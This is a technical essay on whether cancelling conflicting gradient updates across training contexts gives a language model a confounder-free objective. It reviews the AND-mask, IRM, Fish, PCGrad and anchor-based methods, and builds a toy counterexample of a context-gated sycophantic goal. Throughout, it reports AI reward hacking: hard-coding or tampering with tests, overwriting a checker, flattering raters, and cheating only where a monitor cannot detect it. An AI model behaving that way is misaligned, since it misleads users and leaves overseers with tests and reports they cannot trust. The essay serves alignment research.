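# Does cancelling confounders in training updates guarantee a confounder-free internal objective?

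## The argument from agreeing updates to a clean objective

Developers usually train a large language model on many kinds of task at once, scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more common. The scores are flawed in different ways for different tasks. An automatic checker can give full marks to code that passes the tests but does not work, and a person judging a conversation can give high marks to an answer that flatters. One remedy is to compare the adjustments from different tasks and keep only those that agree. If the flaws differ from task to task, they should cancel, leaving whatever the tasks have in common.

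This remedy would be very useful if it worked, because nobody would have to find the flaws first. But it acts on numbers inside the model, and people hope it will shape what the finished model pursues, including in situations that training never included. Showing that the first leads to the second takes an argument with several steps, some much more likely to hold than others.

### How rewards change a model

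A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training sets. The model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report, has 550 billion of them. Training changes them in small steps. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that is low when the model does well. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a step against the gradient lowers the loss:

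$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. When the data come from several sources, the usual loss is an average over the sources. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step is the average of the steps that the sources would produce separately.

In reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of training, nobody has to supply a correct answer. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, some procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the update makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. NVIDIA ran one such stage over software engineering, search, mathematics, safety, chat and about a dozen other kinds of task together, with a batch size of 8,192 and 16 attempts per sample. Mixing seems to be close to a necessity: according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report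 on a smaller model in the same family, training on all 21 kinds of task at once gave stable gains, while training on a single kind caused severe regressions elsewhere. It also has a cost. As the kinds of task multiply, each supplies only a small part of any batch, which NVIDIA found dilutes its learning signal. (Any method that compares the tasks' pushes has to estimate each push from that small part.)

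From here on, a *context* is a recognisable training or deployment situation, such as coding with automatic tests or chat with a human rater. Research on invariant learning, which looks for patterns that hold across differing datasets, uses "environment" to mean much the same thing. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "context" to mean different wordings and formats of the same underlying request. An *update signal* is the direction in which a batch of experience from a context would change the parameters. It is usually a gradient, signed so that following it improves the score.

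### An assistant with two flawed rewards

Suppose developers train an assistant in two contexts. In coding, it earns reward when its program passes tests it can see. In chat, it earns reward when a human rater likes the answer, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them. The developers want the assistant to be helpful in both contexts.

Passing the visible tests and agreeing with the rater are both *context-specific confounders*. A context-specific confounder earns reward in one context without being part of the intended objective, and its link to reward differs in other contexts. Both examples have close real counterparts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that exercised each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but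 did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that go beyond writing brittle code and hard-code answers to the tests or tamper with the tests themselves.

For chat, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild bias in raters becomes a stronger one in the model. Developers fit a reward model, a second model whose scores predict which of two answers a rater will prefer, and then train the assistant against those scores. In the idealised case the trained assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

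$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training presses for reward. Suppose the earlier model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. Agreement then rises to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and to 95% at $\beta = 3$. In their experiments Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in the learned reward were common.

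It is still a simplification to say that training rewards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with the largest margins often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Reward is also not the only source of the habit of agreeing. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and present in every version after it. But every base model deferred to claims already in the prompt, before any human rater had scored its answers.

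### The reward and what the model pursues

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the standard objection to saying that the assistant "wants" reward, or that its goal is whatever the reward measures. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless they were already helping to produce the behaviour. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This describes how reward changes the network, but not what the network ends up steering towards.

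Selection by reward also favors things equally when they always occur together. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Likewise, on coding tasks where working programs pass the tests and all others fail, the reward cannot distinguish a model that aims at working code from one that aims at passing tests.

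Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which directly raise or lower the probability of actions, and acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model makes a difference the essay does not analyse. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, cites the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The argument about cancelling depends only on the weaker claim that a reward function does not by definition determine what a trained model pursues.

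*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives decent experimental support for that weaker point. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. The training reward depended on whether the check passed, while a hidden score recorded whether the expression solved the original problem. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at the arithmetic. One of the two, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed the target to match an expression it could compute. A 7-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of them dishonest. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96% of final tests, nearly always by overwriting the checker. Models trained on the same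 reward therefore ended up doing honest arithmetic or cheating in one of two different ways, depending on the model and its earlier training.

The question concerns the *internal objective*, which is whatever in the trained model systematically selects its actions towards some outcomes, as distinct from the reward used in training. It need not be an explicit goal written in the network, and researchers dispute whether models have unified goals at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which tendencies training strengthens, gives the example of a coding agent rewarded for tests passed plus a reward model's score. Several motivations would score equally well there. The agent might seek reward itself, seek long-run power and behave well in training to get it, or have a patchwork of narrower drives, perhaps one for each reward function. A follow-up, *clarifying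 the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes such a patchwork as hard-coding test cases and saying sycophantic things to the user, which is nearly the same as the assistant with two flawed rewards. All of these motivations can produce the same behavior in training but very different behavior afterwards.

### The premises

*Cancelling* means combining the update signals from several contexts to remove or reduce the pushes they disagree on. The argument for expecting this to produce a clean objective is as follows.

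1. Context-specific confounders push the weights in conflicting directions.
2. Keeping only the agreed pushes therefore removes the confounders' influence on the weights.
3. A model shaped only by agreed pushes pursues the same objective in every context, including new ones.

Conclusion: the model's internal objective is free of context-specific confounders.

A toy version of the assistant shows why the argument is appealing. Suppose, unrealistically, that this assistant has one parameter for each of three tendencies, and that a batch from each context gives the update signals below.

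| | Working out what the user needs | Matching the visible tests | Agreeing with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Chat | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Average of the two | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Agreed pushes only | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Training on coding weakens the tendency to agree with users, because going along with a user's wrong guess about a bug produces failing code. Training on chat weakens the tendency to match tests, because raters dislike answers that fit only one example. Ordinary averaging still strengthens both confounders, since each gains more in the context that rewards it than it loses in the other, while cancelling leaves only the helpful tendency. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) compares averaging to a logical OR, which keeps a pattern that helps in any context, and its alternative to a logical AND, which keeps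 a pattern only if it helps across contexts.

Premise 1 depends on the minus signs in the table, and nothing guarantees them. Coding might have no effect on agreement, which would put a 0 where the table has −1. A rule that removes only opposed pushes would then let the flattery through. A stricter rule, requiring every context to push the same way, would stop it, but would also stop any useful skill that only one context exercises. Rewards for different aims sometimes conflict in practice. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found that most training methods made three objectives interfere on Qwen2.5 models, yet all three improved together on Qwen3-1.7B-Base under the same procedure. Whether two rewards conflict evidently depends on the model as well as on the rewards.

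The argument depends most on premise 3. Its intuitive support comes from an example in Parascandolo and colleagues about two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One book has red arrows that give away the answers, and the other has handwritten solutions. A learner could solve further puzzles from these books either by using both shortcuts or by learning chess, but only chess would help with a third book. Neither shortcut can be learned from the other book, so a learner that kept only what it could learn from both should end up with chess. Parascandolo and colleagues call the two-shortcut solution a "patchwork" and hypothesize that inconsistency between contexts distinguishes such solutions.

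The chess case, though, involves learning how to get from a position to a move, which is separate from learning an objective. The assistant could have a single, excellent understanding of what users need and still use it for different ends in different contexts. An internal feature could register which context it is in, and a *context-gated goal* could influence behaviour only when that feature takes certain values. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the general danger that a proxy goal can lead to much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour in a new environment. Wang and colleagues trained models to respond to the intent behind a request whatever its wording, and gained 33.49% in consistency outside the training distribution. This is encouraging evidence about behaviour,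 but behavioural results alone do not show which objective produced it.

Also, no actual language model is "shaped only by agreed pushes". Reward-based training starts from a network that has already been trained on trillions of words and usually also trained to imitate many worked examples. The deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models and the tendency to cheat that Khalifa and colleagues traced to 1.2% of the imitation data would already be in the weights before the first update signal was cancelled. The conclusion can therefore fairly cover only confounders that reward-based training would otherwise have added.

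A confounder that is rewarded in every context never makes update signals disagree, so the argument does not cover it. Reward itself, as an objective, is an important candidate. Turner notes that with a broad range of tasks, every task might strengthen cognition aimed at reward, while each task-specific habit is strengthened only by its own task. An assistant that works out what the current grader likes and supplies it would have the same objective in every context, but would still game the tests in coding and flatter the rater in chat.

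### Guaranteed, likely, or possible

People can hold the conclusion at three strengths, and the evidence that would count against it is different for each.

If cancelling *guarantees* an objective free of context-specific confounders, then no training run that keeps only agreed updates can produce a goal that changes with context. A single counterexample would refute this, even a tiny, artificial network. The network would have to be trained with only agreed updates and still pursue test-passing when it detects coding and approval when it detects chat.

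A contrived network would barely weaken the claim that a clean objective is the *likely* result. To challenge that claim, someone would have to apply cancelling to realistic models, with the sorts of contexts that developers use, and find that a large share of the runs still produced context-gated goals. Showing that cancelling beats ordinary averaging would not be enough to support the claim, since a method can reduce the number of bad outcomes and still leave them in the majority.

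The weakest version of the argument is that cancelling confounders might produce a clean objective, and that developers should test the model before relying on it. The first claim would fail if the agreeing updates were too few or too weak to teach the intended objective at all, which could happen when the contexts have little in common. The second would be weakened if no available test could distinguish a model with a shared objective from one with context-gated goals.

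## Methods that keep only the updates on which contexts agree

Ordinary training already cancels some confounders. If contexts $e = 1, \dots, d$ each supply a gradient $g_e$, a normal step follows their average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{e=1}^{d} g_e$$

Equal and opposite pushes cancel in this sum, but one-sided pushes remain. If coding pushes a parameter by +3 and chat has no effect on it, averaging moves it by +1.5. Adding more contexts dilutes the push but doesn't remove it. With 21 contexts it shrinks to about +0.14 per step, but it always points the same way, so it adds up over thousands of steps.

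Parascandolo and colleagues trace this to how training collects information from examples. It computes each example's gradient separately, and every pattern in a single example looks relevant. Only the rule for combining the gradients can separate shared patterns from local ones, and averaging favors fast learning over making that distinction. Researchers have proposed several stricter rules. Each compares one property across contexts and leaves the others unconstrained, so its effect depends on which property it compares.

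### Agreement on signs: the AND-mask

The AND-mask of Parascandolo and colleagues works parameter by parameter. It takes the average gradient and sets to zero every component on whose sign too few contexts agree. For parameter $j$ the mask is

$$[m_\tau]_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left| \sum_{e=1}^{d} \operatorname{sign}\big([g_e]_j\big) \right| \ge \tau d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

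and the update is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, m_\tau \odot \bar g$, where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The threshold $\tau$ runs from 0, which is plain averaging, to 1, which requires every context to agree. With ten contexts and $\tau = 0.6$, eight must share a sign.

The rule compares only the signs of the gradients, not their sizes. Parascandolo and colleagues began with the geometric mean of the gradients, which is small whenever any one of them is small, but settled on counting signs partly because common optimisers rescale each component anyway. As a result, a large gradient from coding and a barely measurable one from chat count as full agreement if their signs match.

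The purpose of the mask is to prevent patchwork solutions like the pair of chess shortcuts, and a tiny network gives a second example. It has two hidden units and must learn a curve with two steps in it. Context A contains the data around the first step, and context B the data around the second. Training can use one unit for each step. Changing the weight on the second unit from 1 to −0.5 then makes almost no difference in A and ruins the fit in B. Parascandolo and colleagues turn this into an inconsistency score for a trained model $\theta^*$:

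$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) = \max_{e,\,e'} \; \max_{\theta \in N_e} \left| L_{e'}(\theta) - L_e(\theta) \right|$$

Here $N_e$ is the connected region around $\theta^*$ in which the loss in context $e$ changes by at most $\epsilon$. The score is high, which is bad, if parts of the model can change with little effect on the loss in one context but a large increase in another. An assistant with one component for passing tests and a separate one for pleasing raters would probably score high.

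This score is close to what the argument for a clean objective requires, but it describes a finished model, and the mask filters individual training steps without computing the score. The derivation that connects the two assumes that the loss is quadratic near the solution and that parameters do not interact. A convergence theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the *masked* gradient is close to zero. That point could be a good solution, or it could be one where the loss is still high and gradients from different contexts disagree.

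Another theorem covers noise, modelled as gradients of $n$ parameters that are independent random draws centred on zero. The expected squared length of the average gradient is then proportional to $n/d$. For the masked gradient it is at most of order $n/c^d$, for some $c$ between 1 and 2, provided the threshold requires more than a bare majority. So masking shrinks random updates exponentially as the number of contexts grows. If all contexts must agree, a parameter is updated only when its $d$ random signs match, which has probability $2^{1-d}$. That is about 0.2% for ten contexts but 50% for two, so an assistant trained only on coding and chat would get little protection. A confounder also pushes the same way in its own context batch after batch, unlike the random noise in the theorem. The theorem fits best when there are many contexts and their confounders point in unrelated directions.

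In the paper's synthetic task, each input has 2 dimensions that form interlocking spirals, which reveal the correct class in every context, and 32 dimensions that contain a shortcut. Each of the 32 training contexts has its own randomly drawn shortcut. When the contexts are pooled, a simple linear rule can use the shortcuts to reach perfect training accuracy, while the spirals are slow to learn. The shortcuts are random in the test data. Standard regularisers, and a method that makes contexts indistinguishable to a classifier, did no better than chance. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, and its best runs used $\tau = 1$. Ordinary training also learned the spirals eventually, but it needed 1,024 contexts.

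The CIFAR-10 experiment used small photographs in ten classes and treated each photograph as its own context. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the photographs shared no pattern to learn, but an ordinary network memorised the labels anyway. Raising the agreement threshold slightly above zero prevented this, and the masked network still generalised when trained on correct labels. Parascandolo and colleagues then shuffled only 25% of the labels. The best threshold was 0.2, which requires 48 examples in a batch of 80 to agree. On the mislabelled photographs, the masked network matched the wrong labels well below chance because it gave the true classes. Its test accuracy rose slowly throughout training, while the ordinary network's accuracy peaked early and then declined.

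The last experiment comes closest to training an agent. In the game CoinRun, an agent jumps over obstacles to collect a coin, and every level has a different layout and appearance. A network learned to imitate an expert player from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels, and was tested on 2,000 states from 2,000 new levels. For efficiency, this version of the method drew each batch from one level and kept a running average of signs for the mask. After 1,024 tuning trials for each method, the best masked runs had a test loss of about 0.0165, lower than that of the best ordinary runs. But because the network copied an expert's choices, the experiment shows only that skill transferred better to new levels. It doesn't show what a learner would pursue if it were trained on a flawed reward.

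A later variant, *CGLearn* (Chowdhury and Terejanu, 2024), replaces the count of signs with the ratio of the mean gradient to its standard deviation across contexts, so the size of the gradients also matters. It freezes a weight when this ratio is low. In linear tests on eight set-ups, each run 50 times, it usually had lower error than both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation. Its version for neural networks compares only the lengths of the gradients in the first layer, so it would count two contexts as consistent if their gradients had equal lengths but opposite directions.

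### One predictor that is best in every context

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) examines the predictor that training arrives at, rather than the agreement of each step. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ that uses them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call the combination an *invariant predictor* if the same $w$ is the best possible classifier in every context. For common loss functions this means that the features have the same relation to the target everywhere. Writing $R^e$ for the average loss in context $e$, the objective is

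$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this very hard to solve. The practical version uses a penalty on a gradient:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

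Now $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss in any context.

IRM can remove a kind of confounder that a sign test keeps. In the paper's example, $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ with some noise added. Two contexts differ only in the variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$, which is 10 in one context and 20 in the other. The best prediction from both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first context and 0.95 in the second, while the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is the same in both. Training in either context raises the weight on $X_2$ from zero, so the AND-mask would let it grow to at least 0.91. IRM rejects $X_2$ because its best weight differs between contexts. Likewise, if flattery earned reward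 in both coding and chat but at different rates, a sign test would keep it and IRM could in principle remove it.

Parascandolo and colleagues dispute that comparing rates is necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two datasets of cow pictures, with grass behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other, and use the difference to rule out grass as a feature of cows. Parascandolo and colleagues reply that the first dataset is enough if each picture is its own context, since 20% of its cows have no grass behind them. They acknowledge that this is a much stricter standard, under which a few mislabelled pictures could lead a learner to discard real features of cows.

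For a linear predictor $v$, the IRM penalty is zero whenever $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ for every context $e$, so that each context's gradient is at right angles to $v$. The gradients can still be large and conflict with each other in all the remaining directions. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some predictors that are not invariant could satisfy both parts of the objective, and later theorems show that some can.

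### Comparing whole gradients

Gradient matching treats each context's gradient as a single arrow. A small step against $g_1$ changes the loss in context 2 by about $-\eta \, g_1 \cdot g_2$, so a positive inner product means that learning from one context helps in the other. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, add the average inner product to the training objective:

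$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{e} L_e \; - \; \gamma \, \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids them by copying the model, training the copy with one small ordinary step on each context in random order, and then moving the original model part of the way towards the copy. Shi and colleagues prove that, for small steps, Fish's update differs from the ordinary training update in the direction that increases the inner products.

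"Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization" illustrates its method, Fish, on a problem with one reliable feature and two confounders that each hold in only one training context. Ordinary training scored 97% in training and 57% in a new context, while Fish scored 93% in both. However, the weights after Fish were 0.4 on the reliable feature and 0.2 on each confounder. Both confounders were still in the model, and the test accuracy did not reveal this.

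Fishr compares how much gradients vary within each context. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), it measures the variance of single-example gradients in each context and then makes those variances similar. In symbols,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{e} L_e + \lambda \, \frac{1}{d} \sum_{e} \left\| v_e - \bar v \right\|^2$$

where $v_e$ lists the variance of the gradient for each parameter in context $e$, and $\bar v$ is the average of these lists. *Fishr* (2021) computes them only for the final classifier and ignores the gradients of the layers that extract features. Two contexts can have equal variances and still push in opposite directions, so this is a much looser kind of agreement than the name "gradient matching" suggests.

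PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, comes from multi-task learning, where the worry is that one task will undo another's progress. If two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2} \, g_j \qquad \text{if } g_i \cdot g_j < 0$$

This does not help the toy assistant with two flawed rewards, even though it sounds like cancelling. The table below gives the combined pushes on working out what the user needs, matching the visible tests and agreeing with the person, in that order. In the middle column, coding pushes by (+2, +3, −1) and chat by (+2, −1, +3). In the last column, neither context affects the other's confounder, so coding pushes by (+2, +3, 0) and chat by (+2, 0, +3).

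| Rule | Each confounder opposed in the other context | Each confounder without effect in the other context |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +2, +1, +1 | +2, +1.5, +1.5 |
| AND-mask, $\tau = 0.5$ | +2, 0, 0 | +2, +1.5, +1.5 |
| AND-mask, $\tau = 1$ | +2, 0, 0 | +2, 0, 0 |
| PCGrad, then averaging | +2.3, +1.1, +1.1 | +2, +1.5, +1.5 |

When the pushes conflict, PCGrad multiplies the ordinary average by 8/7, including the confounders. For any two conflicting gradients of equal length, it likewise rescales the average, though the multiplier varies. In the last column, the inner product is +4 because the shared useful push outweighs everything else, so PCGrad changes nothing. Any test on whole gradients can miss disagreement about a confounder when the gradients agree enough on useful things. Only the AND-mask at full strictness removes the confounders in both cases.

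### Results against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020 to compare these methods under one protocol. It covers seven image datasets, and each method is trained on some contexts (such as photographs and sketches) and tested on another. Shi and colleagues report average test accuracies of 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.1% for Fish. The best of the nine specialised methods reached 67.2%. On a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to demonstrate IRM, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

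Shi and colleagues found larger differences on WILDS, a benchmark of changes that occur in practice, such as a move to a different hospital. Fish was the best method on four of the six datasets they used. In classifying online comments, its accuracy for the worst-off demographic group was 72.8%, against 56.0% for ordinary training. But in recognising animals from camera traps it scored 22.0 against 31.0 (on a measure that weights all species equally), and it was slightly behind on product reviews. Shi and colleagues attribute these two results to the large number of contexts in those datasets (324 and 7,676), which is almost the opposite of what the theorem about random gradients would suggest.

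Shi and colleagues' tests on an artificial dataset give some idea of when agreement helps. The task is to tell squares from ovals, and each context has its own pair of colours that also identifies the shape. With 10 contexts, Fish exceeded 90% accuracy on new colour pairings while ordinary training did no better than chance, but with 40 contexts ordinary training alone reached 95%. Fish needed the correct grouping, and its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the examples were shuffled between the 10 groups.

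These methods have clearly succeeded on datasets whose designers made the confounders differ sharply between contexts and labelled the contexts correctly. On more natural data, the gains are unreliable. This is a reason not to expect a clean result from cancelling, at least if language-model rewards are more like the natural datasets. All these tests also measure prediction in a new context, which is easier to check than an internal objective.

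### Conflict between rewards in language models

Gradients conflict frequently in the reward-based training of language models, but often for reasons unrelated to confounders. *GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients of different questions in the same batch, on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and found that 262 of 563 pairs had a negative inner product. *DaGRPO* (2025) describes how cancelling can also remove wanted learning. Right and wrong answers to a question often share the same sound reasoning steps, so training reinforces those steps in one answer and penalizes them in another, and the signal for them approaches zero. A filter that discards every disagreement could lose much of this wanted learning.

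Objectives can also damage each other when their gradients barely conflict. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* trained models to be accurate, concise and clear at once, using nine standard ways of combining objectives and one new one. On a mathematics benchmark, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a final score of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when the reward was a simple weighted sum of all three objectives. The largest loss, a fall in accuracy of 0.42 from its peak, came with MGDA, which looks for a direction that improves every objective at once. Of the methods compared, MGDA is the most similar to gradient agreement, although the three objectives applied to the same questions and were not separate contexts.

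The paper explains such results with a covariance law. For an idealised update of size $\eta$ from policy $p$ to $p^+$, the average value of objective $m$ changes by

$$r_m(p^+) - r_m(p) = \eta \, \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \big( r_m(x,y), \, s(x,y) \big) \Big] + O(\eta^2)$$

where $s$ is the combined score that training maximises. An objective improves if, on average over prompts, the answers that score well overall also tend to do well on that objective. The proof only needs $r_m$ to be bounded, so $r_m$ could equally be a measure of how flattering an answer is. If flattery raises the score in chat and makes no difference in coding, the average covariance is positive and flattery increases. This is the one-sided push again, in terms of rewards. The law covers a single step, and it failed to predict some of the later declines in the experiments.

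Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), the method of Wang and colleagues, also works with rewards and does not compare gradients. It starts from V-REx, an earlier penalty on the variance of the losses across contexts. With two contexts, the gradient of that penalty is proportional to

$$(R_1 - R_2)(\nabla R_1 - \nabla R_2)$$

This shrinks the gap between the losses, but one way to shrink it is to get worse in the better context. AIR prevents that by choosing one reliable context as an anchor and pulling the others towards it:

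$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_{c \neq \text{anchor}} \big( R_c - \operatorname{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}] \big)^2$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the anchor's loss as a fixed number. An anchor is a version of a request whose answer can be checked automatically, such as a multiple-choice version. AIR strengthens learning on the open-ended version if it receives less reward than the anchor, and weakens learning on it if it receives suspiciously more.

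Wang and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same prompt. They counted how often the model handled every version of a request correctly. It did so for 13.7% of unfamiliar safety requests with GRPO alone, 8.8% with V-REx added and 60.8% with AIR. In mathematics, where nearly all versions are checkable, the three methods scored within 4 percentage points of each other on familiar problems. The researchers also replaced the reward for open-ended answers with a crude check for phrases such as "I am sorry". The models trained with GRPO and AIR both learned to satisfy the check, but an independent judge found that only the AIR model still behaved safely.

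These are large improvements, and the V-REx result shows that enforcing similarity between contexts can make a language model worse. But AIR depends on having a trustworthy version of each task, and there is no obvious one for an assistant whose coding tests and chat raters are both flawed.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply gradient agreement between contexts to confounders in the reward training of language models. This may be partly because gradient-level methods need a separate backward pass for each objective, and standard software adds up the gradients of a batch before anyone can compare them.

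Related work changes other parts of the process. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) automatically divides training data into groups and reduces differences in performance between them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make the reward model less sensitive to length and style. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a monitor to detect some of the cheating, and trains the unintended behaviour into a separate set of weights. In six toy environments, this reduced cheating more than any other method tested. Penalising or filtering out the detected cases left a model that cheated almost only in ways the monitor could not detect.

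The nearest case is a method that Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call trusted-direction gradient alignment. They first train briefly on clean, supervised examples and record the main directions $U$ in which the weights change. During reinforcement learning they keep only the part of each gradient $G$ that lies along those directions:

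$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the stronger directions. The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps, and after two passes through the data its true score, measured without the loophole, was zero. With five trusted directions, the true score was still 0.529. Gradient regularisation, which steers training towards regions where the reward changes less sharply, also ended with a true score of zero. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that it prevented a model from gaming an automated judge in other mathematics tasks.

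Deng and colleagues' result is good evidence that restricting the direction of updates can keep a language model from learning a shortcut for at least a few hundred steps. But the result relies on a comparison with clean data, and agreement between several flawed contexts might not identify the same directions. Collecting clean data also requires knowing which examples are free of the flaw, and cancelling was supposed to make that unnecessary.

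## How context-specific goals can pass a gradient-agreement test

Premise 2 was that keeping only the gradient updates that agree across contexts removes the confounders' influence on the weights. A model with three weights is enough to refute it. Gradients from different contexts can conflict on a confounder and still agree perfectly on the confounder combined with a cue to the context. That combination is enough to produce a context-gated goal.

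### A confounder combined with a context cue

Suppose a model's answer can lean towards a claim or away from it. Let $u$ be +1 if the evidence supports the claim and −1 if it doesn't, and let $z$ be +1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if not. The two are independent, with both values equally likely. The developers want the answer to be $u$. In context A, however, the graders prefer answers that lean towards the user's view, and in context B they are so wary of flattery that they prefer answers that lean away from it. The model can see a cue $k$, which is +1 in A and −1 in B. The output that earns full reward is

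$$y = u + kz$$

and the model's own output is a weighted sum of the intended signal, the confounder, and the confounder multiplied by the cue:

$$f = w_1 u + w_2 z + w_3 kz$$

Training starts with all three weights at zero and minimises the squared loss $L_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_e[(f-y)^2]$ in each context. The negative gradient for a weight is the average of $(y-f)$ times the feature that weight multiplies. At the start, this is $\mathbb{E}[(u+z)z] = \mathbb{E}[uz] + \mathbb{E}[z^2] = 0 + 1$ for $w_2$ in context A and $\mathbb{E}[(u-z)z] = -1$ in context B. For $w_3$, the feature in context B is $kz = -z$, so the negative gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(u-z)(-z)] = +1$, the same as in A.

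| Push at the start | $w_1$ (evidence) | $w_2$ (user's view) | $w_3$ (user's view × cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Context B | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| AND-mask, $\tau = 1$ | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The pushes on $w_2$ cancel, as expected from the argument for a clean objective, but nothing cancels the pushes on $w_3$. After $t$ steps, $w_1$ and $w_3$ both equal $1-(1-\eta)^t$ and $w_2$ is still zero. Training converges to $w_1 = w_3 = 1$, where the model fits every example exactly and every gradient is zero.

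The other agreement rules do no better. The inner product of the two contexts' gradients is $(1-w_1)^2$, whatever the other two weights are. It is never negative, so PCGrad never changes the update, and it doesn't depend on $w_3$, so Fish's extra term never acts on the gate. The variances that Fishr compares are equal in A and B at every step of this path, and so are the losses that V-REx compares.

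In a new context with $k = 3$, where the mark of A is three times as strong, the model outputs $u + 3z$, which always has the sign of $z$. It therefore sides with the user regardless of the evidence, even though the gradients from both contexts fully agreed on every update that produced this model.

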